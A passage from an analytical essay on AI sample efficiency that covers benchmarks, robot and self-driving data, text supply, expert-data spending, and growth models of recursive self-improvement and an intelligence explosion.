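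Prior training could affect ARC-AGI-3 scores as well, even though the games used for official scores are private, because developers can train a model on many similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with earlier versions of the benchmark. Gemini 3 used the correct ARC number codes for colours in its reasoning, although its prompt had not mentioned them.

*Learn2Play Bench* reduces this problem by using unfamiliar rules, and its results show that models with higher scores do not always improve faster. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score of the 11 models that Li and colleagues compared in one harness, at 61.0, and improved by 5.2 points per round. Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 51.1 but improved by 6.3 points per round. The best human player of each game improved by 7.3, though these were the best of 21 to 30 people. Changing the harness raised Claude Opus 5's rate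 from 5.1 to 6.6, so the rate depends on the harness as well as the model.

Working speed is a problem mainly for *EdgeBench*, which measures time by the clock. A model that writes faster or runs on faster chips can do more work in two hours. The number of submissions doesn't fully show this extra work, because agents can run many tests of their own between submissions.

ARC-AGI-3 does not measure learning by elapsed time, but its scores also leave out the cost of computation. Testing GPT-6 Astra on 55 games cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid human players about $13 per game before bonuses. As with replay and larger networks, more computation can substitute for experience.

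The three-month doubling time also rests on little evidence. It comes from 18 tasks and from models released between September 2025 and May 2026, according to ByteDance Seed. The doubling cannot continue for long on the same tasks, because an agent that starts at 7 points out of 100 can gain at most 93. If the best model now gains 30 points in two hours, there is room for fewer than two more doublings.

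Training sample efficiency has improved more slowly where researchers have measured it well. For example, Dorner found that sample efficiency in reinforcement learning doubled every 4 to 24 months.

These rates are not directly comparable with the three-month figure. Dorner measured how many samples agents needed to reach a fixed score, whereas *EdgeBench* measures how many points agents score in a fixed time. An agent that scores twice as many points in that time does not necessarily need half as much experience to reach a given score. Agents may also learn faster during a task because they had more training beforehand. An agent that needs half as many attempts at a new game may have practised on far more games before its parameters were fixed.

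## Robots, vehicles and laboratories, where data arrive in real time

An agent that writes software can often test its work within seconds, and an Atari simulator can produce thousands of frames per second. But a robot arm takes several seconds to pick up a cup, a car takes a minute or two to cover a mile, and a cell culture may take days to respond to a drug. Faster chips don't speed up these physical tasks, so the number of samples a system needs largely determines how long it takes to learn.

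### The arithmetic of a robot fleet

The number of trials a group of machines can complete is

trials per day = machines × hours per day × trials per hour.

Suppose ten robots each work 20 hours a day and take four minutes per attempt at a task, including resetting the scene. Together they make 10 × 20 × 15 = 3,000 attempts a day. If their control network needs 90,000 attempts to learn the task, training takes 30 days.

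| Change | Attempts needed | Days | Robot-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90,000 | 30 | 6,000 |
| Ten times more robots | 90,000 | 3 | 6,000 |
| Ten times the sample efficiency | 9,000 | 3 | 600 |
| Both | 9,000 | 0.3 | 600 |

More robots and better sample efficiency save the same amount of time, but only better sample efficiency reduces wear, breakages and human supervision. However, a company can order 90 more robots at once, while a tenfold gain in sample efficiency takes research. That gain would take 1 to 2.5 years at the rate Dorner found for controlling simulated bodies from camera images, which was one doubling every 4 to 9 months.

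For several years, robots have been able to learn simple skills on real hardware within hours. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and colleagues used the Dreamer method to teach a four-legged robot to walk in about an hour. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports how training time changed with the number of robots. Robot arms started from a network trained on nearly 100 human demonstrations, then practised moving a bowl until they succeeded in 80 percent of attempts.

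| Robot arms | Attempts per arm | Total attempts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 150 | about 150 | about 1 hour |
| 2 | 325 | 650 | about 2 hours |
| 4 | 147 | 588 | about 1 hour |
| 8 | 64 | 512 | 25 minutes |

The times for one and four arms assume the same pace as the eight-arm run, about 23 seconds per attempt. Going from two arms to eight made learning about five times faster, slightly more than the fourfold increase in arms. But eight arms were little more than twice as fast as one, because the single arm needed far fewer attempts in total. The researchers explain that one arm always sees the same background, while a network shared by several arms must handle different backgrounds and camera angles. Handling that variety may also make the shared network more useful afterwards, a benefit that the comparison of times doesn't measure.

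### Miles driven by learners, Waymo and Tesla

Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is 600 miles.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven more than 300 million autonomous miles, according to Alphabet's chief executive in 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). This is about 500,000 times the learner's total. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the current pace at about 50 million miles a quarter. In August, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gave a total of only "more than 200 million", which was either out of date or based on a narrower definition.

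By May 2026, Tesla's customers had driven more than 10 billion miles with its supervised system, which needs a driver ready to take over. In late April they were adding about 29 million miles a day, according to 一电快讯's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里* (2026). At that rate, the total would have passed 16 billion by early December, about 27 million times the learner's 600 miles.

These ratios exclude what the teenager learned before the first lesson. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours. If the cars also average 30 miles per hour, Waymo's total driving time is about 100 times that, and Tesla's is nearly 6,000 times. Patel puts the gap at three to four orders of magnitude even after counting childhood, which matches Tesla's figure but not Waymo's.

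Even the smaller ratios probably overstate how much data the systems need. Waymo's software could already drive when its cars covered those miles, and it learns very little from a mile on an empty road. Total mileage is also a poor guide to ability. Tesla has more than 50 times Waymo's mileage, but its robotaxis had covered only 1 million miles without supervision by early September, according to Dow (2026) in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari says in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it is unclear whether this includes supervised driving.

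Rare situations are harder to handle than ordinary driving. In November 2026, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to intervene, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). If a car meets a particular kind of roadworks once in a million miles, 300 million miles of driving provide only about 300 examples.

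Rare events also make testing slow. If human drivers have a certain kind of crash once every N miles, a system with the same crash rate would drive 3N miles without one about 5 percent of the time, since e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system is safer therefore takes at least 3N miles. For a crash that happens once in 100 million miles, that is 300 million miles, or 18 months at Waymo's current pace. A more sample-efficient learner would need fewer miles for training but as many for this test, and a major change to the software might require repeating the test.

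### Simulated miles and the computer in the car

An essay on the web forum LessWrong, written partly in answer to Byrnes, describes how Waymo and Tesla already use learned simulators, the world models discussed earlier. Waymo's simulator generates the camera images and laser measurements that a car would receive, and the company trains its driving software on billions of simulated miles. Tesla trains inside a simulator built from its customers' video.

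A simulator can turn one recorded near miss into thousands of variations, which is especially valuable for rare events. But the simulator is also trained on recorded driving, so it may be least accurate in situations the cars have rarely encountered.

The essay argues that the size of the car's network is now a more important limit than the lack of a world model. A simulator can run in a data centre, but the network that steers has to run on the car's own computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for 32 billion parameters at four bits each if nothing else used the memory. If one parameter is equivalent to one synapse, a network that size is more than 3,000 times smaller than a human brain.

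If driving follows a scaling law like the one for text, more miles reduce only the error from limited data, not the error from the model's limited size. Tesla and Waymo would then face a ceiling on reliability until they installed larger computers that could run larger models. This is plausible, but no published scaling law shows where the ceiling is. Waymo says its cars already crash far less often than human drivers, so the ceiling on ordinary roads may be well above the human level.

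The essay also gives a rough 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of driving around the clock at 30 miles per hour is about half a million miles, roughly 1/600 of Waymo's total. The network would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current computer. Byrnes thinks the obstacle is a missing algorithm rather than network size.

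### How robots improve with more demonstrations

Language models could start from text that people had already written. Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that no comparable public stock of robot data exists. The traditional way to collect robot data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and movements. Each hour of recording occupies both a robot and a person. The operator usually can't feel what the robot touches, and only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

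Demonstrations help, but with diminishing returns. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), the average score rose from 0.28 without pretraining to 0.47 after pretraining on 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 on 250,000 and 0.58 on a million. The shortfall from a perfect score fell from 0.53 to 0.42 as the data grew tenfold. If the trend continued, halving the shortfall would take nearly a thousand times as many demonstrations.

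Precise tasks can need far more data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) fitted results from simulated tasks with

log N = m / (P − c) + n.

N is the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate, P is the largest error the task allows, and c is a limit set by the system. The constants m and n depend on the task. Suppose that reducing the allowed error from 2 millimetres above c to 1 millimetre above it multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by ten. Reducing it to half a millimetre then multiplies the number by a further 100, and reducing it to a quarter of a millimetre by a further 10,000. Better sensors or motors, which might lower c, could save more data than a better learning algorithm.

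Recent projects avoid most teleoperation by recording people instead of robots. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on video from head-mounted cameras and estimates of the wearers' hand movements, then fine-tuned each network on robot demonstrations, usually 100 per task. Across five tasks, such as sorting cards and unscrewing bottle caps, the robots' average task-completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours, a gain of nearly 0.1 per doubling of video.

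Zheng and colleagues also report that the error in predicting hand movements followed

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln D,

where D is the amount of human video. They define D in hours, but the error would then fall below zero at about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, in which case the error fell from 0.024 to 0.015. Even then it would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the trend has to bend before that point.

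The paper's best method adds a middle stage with 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, both from similar tabletop scenes. After this stage, a robot learned to fold a shirt with 88 percent success from one robot demonstration and 100 human demonstrations of the task. The method therefore reduced the robot data needed, but not the total number of demonstrations.

Generalist AI, a robotics company, reported similar savings on a larger scale in April 2026. It pretrained its GEN-1 model on more than 500,000 hours of data, mostly from people wearing recording devices and none from robots. After about an hour of robot data per task, GEN-1 succeeded 99 percent of the time on three tasks, including folding boxes and packing phones. The company's previous model averaged 64 percent, and a network without pretraining averaged 19 percent.

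Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a later model that can copy a task from one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, without changing its parameters. It succeeded 59 percent of the time on ten short, simple tasks, and 83 percent after brief training on five minutes of data per task. As with language models, this quick learning depends on a very large amount of earlier training data. Both sets of results come from the company's own tests on tasks it chose.

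The evidence on robot scaling is still thin. *Physical AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 327 papers that found that robot performance improved as a power law in data, model size and compute, and faster than performance on language tasks. But few of the studies are controlled, and researchers often estimate success rates from tens or hundreds of trials. A robot that succeeds in 14 of 20 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 48 to 86 percent.

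High reliability takes many more trials to confirm. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure, by the same reasoning as for crashes. GEN-1 folds a box in 12 seconds, so this would take one robot 100 hours, or ten robots 10 hours.

General-purpose robots may need far more data than anyone has collected. In *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*, 董 reports an informed guess by Yao Maoqing, a partner at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, that robots will need about 100 million hours of data before they can do common tasks out of the box. Ten thousand people recording 2,000 hours a year would take five years to collect that, while 100,000 people would take six months. Because people can record at the same time, the amount of data is limited more by money than by time.

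### Laboratories and clinical trials

Automated laboratories can run many experiments, but far fewer than a computer can simulate. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days to find a better mixture for producing hydrogen from water using light. The robot could vary ten quantities. Testing every combination of just three levels of each would take 59,049 experiments, or nearly two years at that pace. Instead, an algorithm chose each batch based on earlier results, and the robot found mixtures six times as active as the first ones.

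Choosing experiments well saves samples but can take longer, because each choice has to wait for earlier results. Suppose a biologist wants to find the lowest of 1,000 possible doses that affects a cell culture, each culture takes two weeks, and the results are always clear.

| Rounds | Cultures per round | Total cultures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 | 2 weeks |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 4 weeks |
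| 5 | 3 | 15 | 10 weeks |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 20 weeks |

A laboratory that can grow only 31 cultures at a time would need more than a year to test all the doses, but it finishes in four weeks with the second plan. No plan takes less than two weeks, however many machines the laboratory has.

For medicines, the shortest possible round is much longer. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a lung-scarring drug that it found with AI. Phase 3 trials are the large trials that usually come before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

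A better drug could make such a trial smaller, because the number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. But each patient still has to take it long enough for the benefit, and any slow side effects, to appear. If that takes a year, recruiting from ten times as many hospitals would fill the trial sooner but would not shorten each patient's year of treatment. An early measurement that reliably predicted the outcome could shorten the wait, though researchers would need completed trials to show that it was reliable.

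### Which AI research has to wait

Most research on language models doesn't depend on data of this kind, because a program can check a proof or run a software test almost at once, and trying a new training method mainly takes compute. Self-driving cars, general-purpose robots and AI for drug discovery do depend on such data, so they could lag behind rapid progress in software for a time, even if AI systems did all the research.

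Simulation relaxes the limit most where it matches reality closely. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robotics to follow the same path as language models, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning in simulation. The GEN-1.5 tests give this some support, because the robot could copy demonstrations recorded entirely in a simulator, although its pretraining had included no simulated data. A simulator of a new drug's effects on the human body over a year would be much harder to build, because the data needed to check it come from the same slow trials.

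## Whether slow learning has held capability back

Slow learning clearly delays progress in robotics and drug trials, where each sample takes significant time to collect. Its effect on language models is harder to judge, because their developers have had trillions of tokens to train on and could usually get more.

An input is a binding constraint if more of it would raise capability while more of the other inputs would add little. One way to test whether sample efficiency has been a binding constraint is to ask how much more capable AI systems would have been, and when, if it had been ten times higher all along and everything else had stayed the same.

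### What a tenfold gain would have been worth

For pretraining, the loss formula gives a rough answer. A learner that is ten times as sample-efficient learns as much from one token as an ordinary learner does from ten. If it uses no more compute per token, its developer can match an ordinary developer who has ten times the compute.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about 5-fold per year since 2020. A tenfold gain would therefore have equaled log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.4 years of growth in compute. Software was improving too, so the gain would have put developers less far ahead in overall progress. If better software cut the compute requirement 3-fold per year, effective compute grew 15-fold per year, and the lead would have been about 10 months.

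However, most known ways to save text use more compute per token. If compute per token also rose tenfold, the developer could afford only a tenth as many tokens and would gain nothing. While text is plentiful,

gain in effective compute = gain in sample efficiency / increase in compute per token.

Once developers are using all the text there is, a method that learns more from each token helps even if it takes a lot of compute. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) also distinguishes a shortage of text from a shortage of compute.

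| | Same compute per token | Ten times the compute per token |
|---|---|---|
| Text is plentiful | Worth ten times more compute | No gain |
| All the text is in use | Data penalty falls 2.3-fold | Data penalty falls 2.3-fold, if the developer can afford the compute |

So far, text as a whole does not seem to have been scarce. By the corrected loss formula, a developer with 5 times more compute should use about 2.2 times more text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that training sets for language models grew about 2.4-fold per year between 2010 and 2024 (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.0). The compute and text figures cover periods that only partly overlap, but developers appear to have found about as much text as they needed for their compute.

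### How much text is left

The latest major estimate of the supply also comes from that June 2024 study. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they put the total at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

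The study estimated that only 10 to 40 percent of this text is good enough for training, but that repeating it could make it equivalent to 3 to 5 times as much text. The two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion. At 2.4-fold growth per year, they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The study's median forecast for this is 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

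Epoch AI, which published the study, adds that the date depends on how developers train. If they train small models on 5 times the compute-optimal amount of text, they reach the limit by 2027. If they train on 100 times that optimal amount, they would have reached it by 2025.

These dates have been revised since the 2022 version of the study, which projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Researchers have now found that well-filtered web pages can match more carefully chosen collections and that repeated text is still useful. The estimate also leaves out most of the text that search engines don't index. Villalobos and colleagues put the whole web at about 3,100 trillion tokens, though developers could not lawfully or easily collect all of it. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes Elon Musk's claim that AI has exhausted all human data, and these figures support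 the objection.

Some kinds of data run short much sooner. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists non-English text, good code, mathematics and medical data as scarce. It also argues that data will be the true limit in the long run, because compute grows much faster than the supply of data. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) states that compute is already "no longer the primary bottleneck". That is hard to reconcile with fivefold yearly growth in training compute, unless developers are wasting most of the increase, but it could become true within a few years.

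### Spreading the cost over many uses

A slow learner can still be cheap if enough people use what it has learned:

cost per use = training cost / number of uses + running cost.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that developers can train models very inefficiently and still make money because they train a model once and use it many times. Nobody would train a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, but a model can do that reading in one training run and then use the skill in billions of sessions.

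Suppose a model needs 10,000 practice tasks to learn a skill, and an expert paid $100 an hour spends four hours preparing each one. The data would cost $4 million, or $400,000 if the model were ten times as sample-efficient.

| Number of uses | Data cost per use | With ten times the sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4 cents | 0.4 cents |
| 100,000 | $40 | $4 |
| 1,000 | $4,000 | $400 |

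If each use saves $50 of human work, a slow learner that needs $4 million of data for a task recovers that cost after 80,000 uses, and a fast learner that needs $400,000 of data recovers it after 8,000. Faster learning would make almost no difference to a common task like summarising a contract. It would matter for the many tasks that are too rare to justify the cost of the data today, or that change before anyone can collect it.

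Common tasks already support a large business. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 1.8 times its compute and infrastructure expense. Slow learning has evidently not stopped models from being useful, though we can't tell from these accounts how much more Anthropic would have earned with models that learned faster.

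Data companies are also trying to get models trained on rarer tasks. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how these companies divide the economy into increasingly narrow fields, as specific as cross-border leveraged buyouts, and hire an expert in each to build a practice environment with realistic documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. Leading developers buy thousands of these environments.

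Patel doubts that this can cover everything. Many jobs regularly involve problems unlike any in the training data, and Patel counts software engineering among them. The share of the economy's work that is like this depends more on the jobs than on AI, and nobody has measured it well.

### What developers pay for expert data

Spending on expert data gives some idea of what slow learning costs. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade training material, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91 percent of this came from companies that build general-purpose models, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the professionals. The best-paid of them can earn $400 an hour (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026).

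Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments. invertedpassion puts the whole data industry at $10 billion. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

This is good evidence that slow learning is expensive, but weaker evidence that it has held capability back. If expert data were a tenth of a developer's training budget, a model that needed a tenth as much data would free 9 percent of the budget, which is little compared with fivefold yearly growth in compute. The real share is not public, but Anthropic alone spent nearly as much on compute and infrastructure in six months as the whole data industry is said to be worth.

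The budget calculation would understate the constraint if developers could not find enough experts in some skills at any price. But even an ideal learner would need some of this data. For example, a list of criteria for a good financial analysis contains information about what clients want that the model could not work out by learning faster from the text it already has.

Patel also takes the speed at which rivals catch up as a sign that data drive most of the progress. When Patel wrote, open models, which anyone can download, were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Rivals can copy much of a leading model's data by training on its answers, but that doesn't reveal its training methods. The inference is plausible but not strong, because methods also spread when companies publish research or hire each other's staff.

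### Comparing fields

On the whole, capability has risen fastest where samples are easy to obtain, as we would expect if low sample efficiency had held it back. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), many people in the industry feared a plateau when developers trained chatbots mainly on human ratings, because the chatbots learned to sound clever without becoming reliable. Software engineering was the exception, since a model could run its code, check whether it worked and try again. Developers then paid professionals in other fields to write criteria for checking a model's work in a similar way.

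| Field | Where feedback comes from | Progress by late 2026 | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A program checks the answer or proof | AI solves famous open problems | One success among many attempts is enough |
| Software | A program runs the code | Models write most of the code at some AI companies | Plenty of public code, and developers need the skill themselves |
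| Law, finance, advertising | Experts write tasks and criteria | Useful but uneven | People disagree about what good work is |
| Driving | Real and simulated miles | Robotaxis carry passengers but struggle with rare situations | Very high safety standards, small onboard computers |
| General-purpose robots | Recordings and real attempts | Reliable on some short tasks | Limited hands and sensors |

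The comparison can't settle the question because, as the last column shows, fields where samples are easy to get also tend to have clear goals, a lot of existing text and the attention of AI companies. The fields also differ in how much failure they tolerate. A program searching for a proof can fail a thousand times before it succeeds, but a self-driving car can't be allowed to fail that often.

Tracking one field over time removes some of these differences. The published mathematical literature did not grow much between 2023 and 2026, yet models went from unreliable arithmetic to solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. During that time, developers began training models on huge numbers of automatically checked attempts. This gave the models far more samples to learn from, and there is little sign that they came to need fewer. Compute also rose, so the automatic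 feedback may not explain all of the improvement.

With this kind of training, developers can use compute to generate more examples wherever a program can check the answers, so sample efficiency matters mainly because it affects the compute bill. Patel points out that the model still has to succeed occasionally to learn anything, which is one reason developers buy worked examples from experts.

Unfamiliar work was long the clearest weakness of models that learn slowly. But ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1 percent to the human level within six months, which shows that models can now master small unfamiliar games without training on those particular games. It is much less certain whether they can do the same in an unfamiliar job, where feedback may take weeks.

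A tenfold gain in sample efficiency would probably have brought progress in language models forward by less than a year and a half, and by much less if it had required more compute. It would have mattered more for rare tasks and for robots. It should become more valuable for language models as training text runs short.

### Byrnes's argument for a sudden jump

The tenfold test assumes a modest improvement. A discovery that made machines learn as efficiently as people would be a much larger one, and Byrnes expects it to bring a sudden jump to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The case in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* depends on four claims:

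1. A new kind of AI will succeed language models.
2. Its abilities will not depend on a large stock of training data.
3. It will need very little compute to go from random parameters to human-level ability.
4. Researchers who pursue a given approach quickly get close to the best efficiency that their hardware and data allow.

If all of this is true, nobody would have to collect data or build a data centre between the first working prototype and a very powerful system. Cheap training would also let researchers test new versions quickly and soon remove the remaining inefficiencies.

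The claim that a new kind of AI is needed is the hardest to test in advance. Byrnes's example of the learner driver shows a gap between people and current algorithms, but language models might close it through gradual changes. If they keep improving before a new method arrives, that method would have to overtake much stronger systems, and the jump it caused would be smaller.

AlphaZero learned chess and Go without human examples, using a perfect simulator, but AlphaStar did badly without human examples in a more complicated game. Outside games, a system that needed no human text would still need some kind of experience, which can be slow to gather. A new drug's effects, for example, would take as long to appear as they do now.

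### Would human-like learning need more compute?

The size of the jump depends mostly on whether better sample efficiency requires more compute per token. Suppose someone closed a 50,000-fold gap in sample efficiency with no extra compute per token. If effective compute otherwise grows 15-fold per year, the gain would equal log 50,000 / log 15 ≈ 4 years of progress at once. If compute per token also rose 50,000-fold, there would be no gain while text was plentiful. This calculation extrapolates the loss formula far beyond the data behind it, but it shows why the two sides disagree so sharply.

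Most methods known to save samples take more compute per sample, and the brain may do the same. By the earlier estimate, one pass of a brain-sized network over a lifetime's language, sights and sounds would take about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A fast gaming chip doing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 19,000 years for that. Byrnes's guess that one such chip is enough can therefore be right only if there is a method that does far less arithmetic than a scaled-up version of today's training.

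The same figure doesn't rule out a jump at a large company, though. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they would finish the run in a little over a day. If the network needed a thousand times as much computation for replay and imagined practice, the run would take about three years. Researchers could then do little trial and error, and Byrnes's argument for rapid improvement would fail until the method needed less computation.

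### How quickly methods approach their limits

Byrnes's evidence that researchers soon reach the limit of an approach comes from language models. Apart from the transformer and the corrected balance between network size and amount of training text, Byrnes thinks better learning algorithms have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent per year. If so, most of what looks like steady invention would come from better data, larger training runs and repeated tuning for new hardware. Byrnes calls this weak evidence and mentions ImageNet as a case that might look different.

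The 44-fold gain in efficiency after AlexNet took researchers seven years, so they did not reach the limit of that approach quickly. The NanoGPT speedrun offers some support for Byrnes, because most of its gain came in the first few months. But entrants were mainly catching up with published research, and researchers working on a truly new method would have less of it to draw on.

Many people associate Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, with the opposite expectation, that powerful AI will arrive in many small steps because somebody will usually build and use a slightly worse version first. When many well-funded teams compete, they should also find most of the large, easy improvements early, so no single discovery is likely to put one team far ahead.

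Byrnes, however, loosely links Christiano with the claim that researchers quickly get close to the limits of a method, and agrees with it. If every existing method is already near its limit, progress within each one is gradual, but a completely new method could still start badly and reach its own, much higher limit within months. The disagreement is about whether such a method exists, and whether early versions would be useful enough for people to notice and develop them before they became dangerous.

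Gradual progress can also be extremely fast. Paul Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026).

### What past jumps looked like

The transformer is probably the best example of a sudden invention in language modelling, yet its effects took years to appear. In the retraining experiments, its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, so the full benefit probably came only as developers used more compute for training.

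The transformer also followed a long period of earlier work. Patel (2026) notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that many researchers had already seen the value of attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer consult earlier tokens directly. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years sooner. Large improvements can therefore go unnoticed for a while, which gives Byrnes's view some support, although the first transformers were not dramatically more capable than their rivals.

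Reasoning models had a faster effect. Since they first appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points per year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Over 26 months, that is a gain of about 30 points instead of 13. Progress sped up rather than jumping all at once, and the comparison may exaggerate the speedup because developers have put most of their effort into reasoning models.

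Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, recalls that researchers built the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs. Both inventions spread well beyond their original purpose. A better learning method found in one field might likewise raise capability in many others at about the same time. But two examples are too few to rule out a larger jump, especially from a discovery that changed sample efficiency as much as Byrnes expects.

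### Why Patel changed views

Patel's data black hole essay remains one of the strongest statements of how inefficiently AI learns, but it left open whether AI systems that learn so slowly could do the research needed to fix the problem. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

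The main reason was models' progress in mathematics. In 2024, models could barely solve problems from a school competition. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where models do best. A training method either lowers the loss or it doesn't, and developers will use one that works even if nobody can explain it.

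If that is right, slow learning may not prevent AI systems from doing the research that would make learning faster. They could practise research on millions of small experiments, much as models practised on millions of mathematics problems, and then find a learning method that needs far less practice. Patel expects this feedback to compress many years of progress into one.

Patel discusses Cindy Wu's objection that most of the difficulty lies in defining the right measure and building the data and environments for it. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as loss on unseen text or how fast a model masters a new video game. Patel also cites the pretraining data experiment described earlier, in which the improvements came from better filtering and synthetic text, work that AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

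That experiment left out expert-written data, which developers now pay so much for, so it is weak evidence that automated researchers could do without such data. The reply about measures is more convincing for pretraining than for skills like advising a client, where the loss is a poor guide to quality.

Others have changed their forecasts less. In a debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil puts the median date for full automation at 2040 but expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

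## Growth models of AI research

Part of the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo is about how two effects would balance if AI systems did AI research. The first is that better software would do more research, which would improve the software again. The second is that researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. Economists have long used growth models to compare these effects in other fields.

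*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) divides the feedback loop into two steps: better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI. In a software intelligence explosion, this loop keeps accelerating progress while hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that it might not, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than the machines improve.

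### Returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same hardware.

Suppose each researcher writes one paper a month, and the number of researchers doubles whenever efficiency doubles. The first doubling takes one researcher 2 months and 2 papers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes two researchers 3 months and the third takes four researchers 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. These times never add up to more than 8 months, however many doublings there are, so the example predicts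 unlimited progress within that time. In reality, physical limits would slow progress at some point.

The tipping point is a factor of two, because the workforce also doubles each time. The general version is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 and that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply to software:

growth rate of Q = θ × I^λ / Q^β.

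Q is the efficiency of the software, I is the research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. It is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns to research are

r = λ / β,

which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, if λ is 1.

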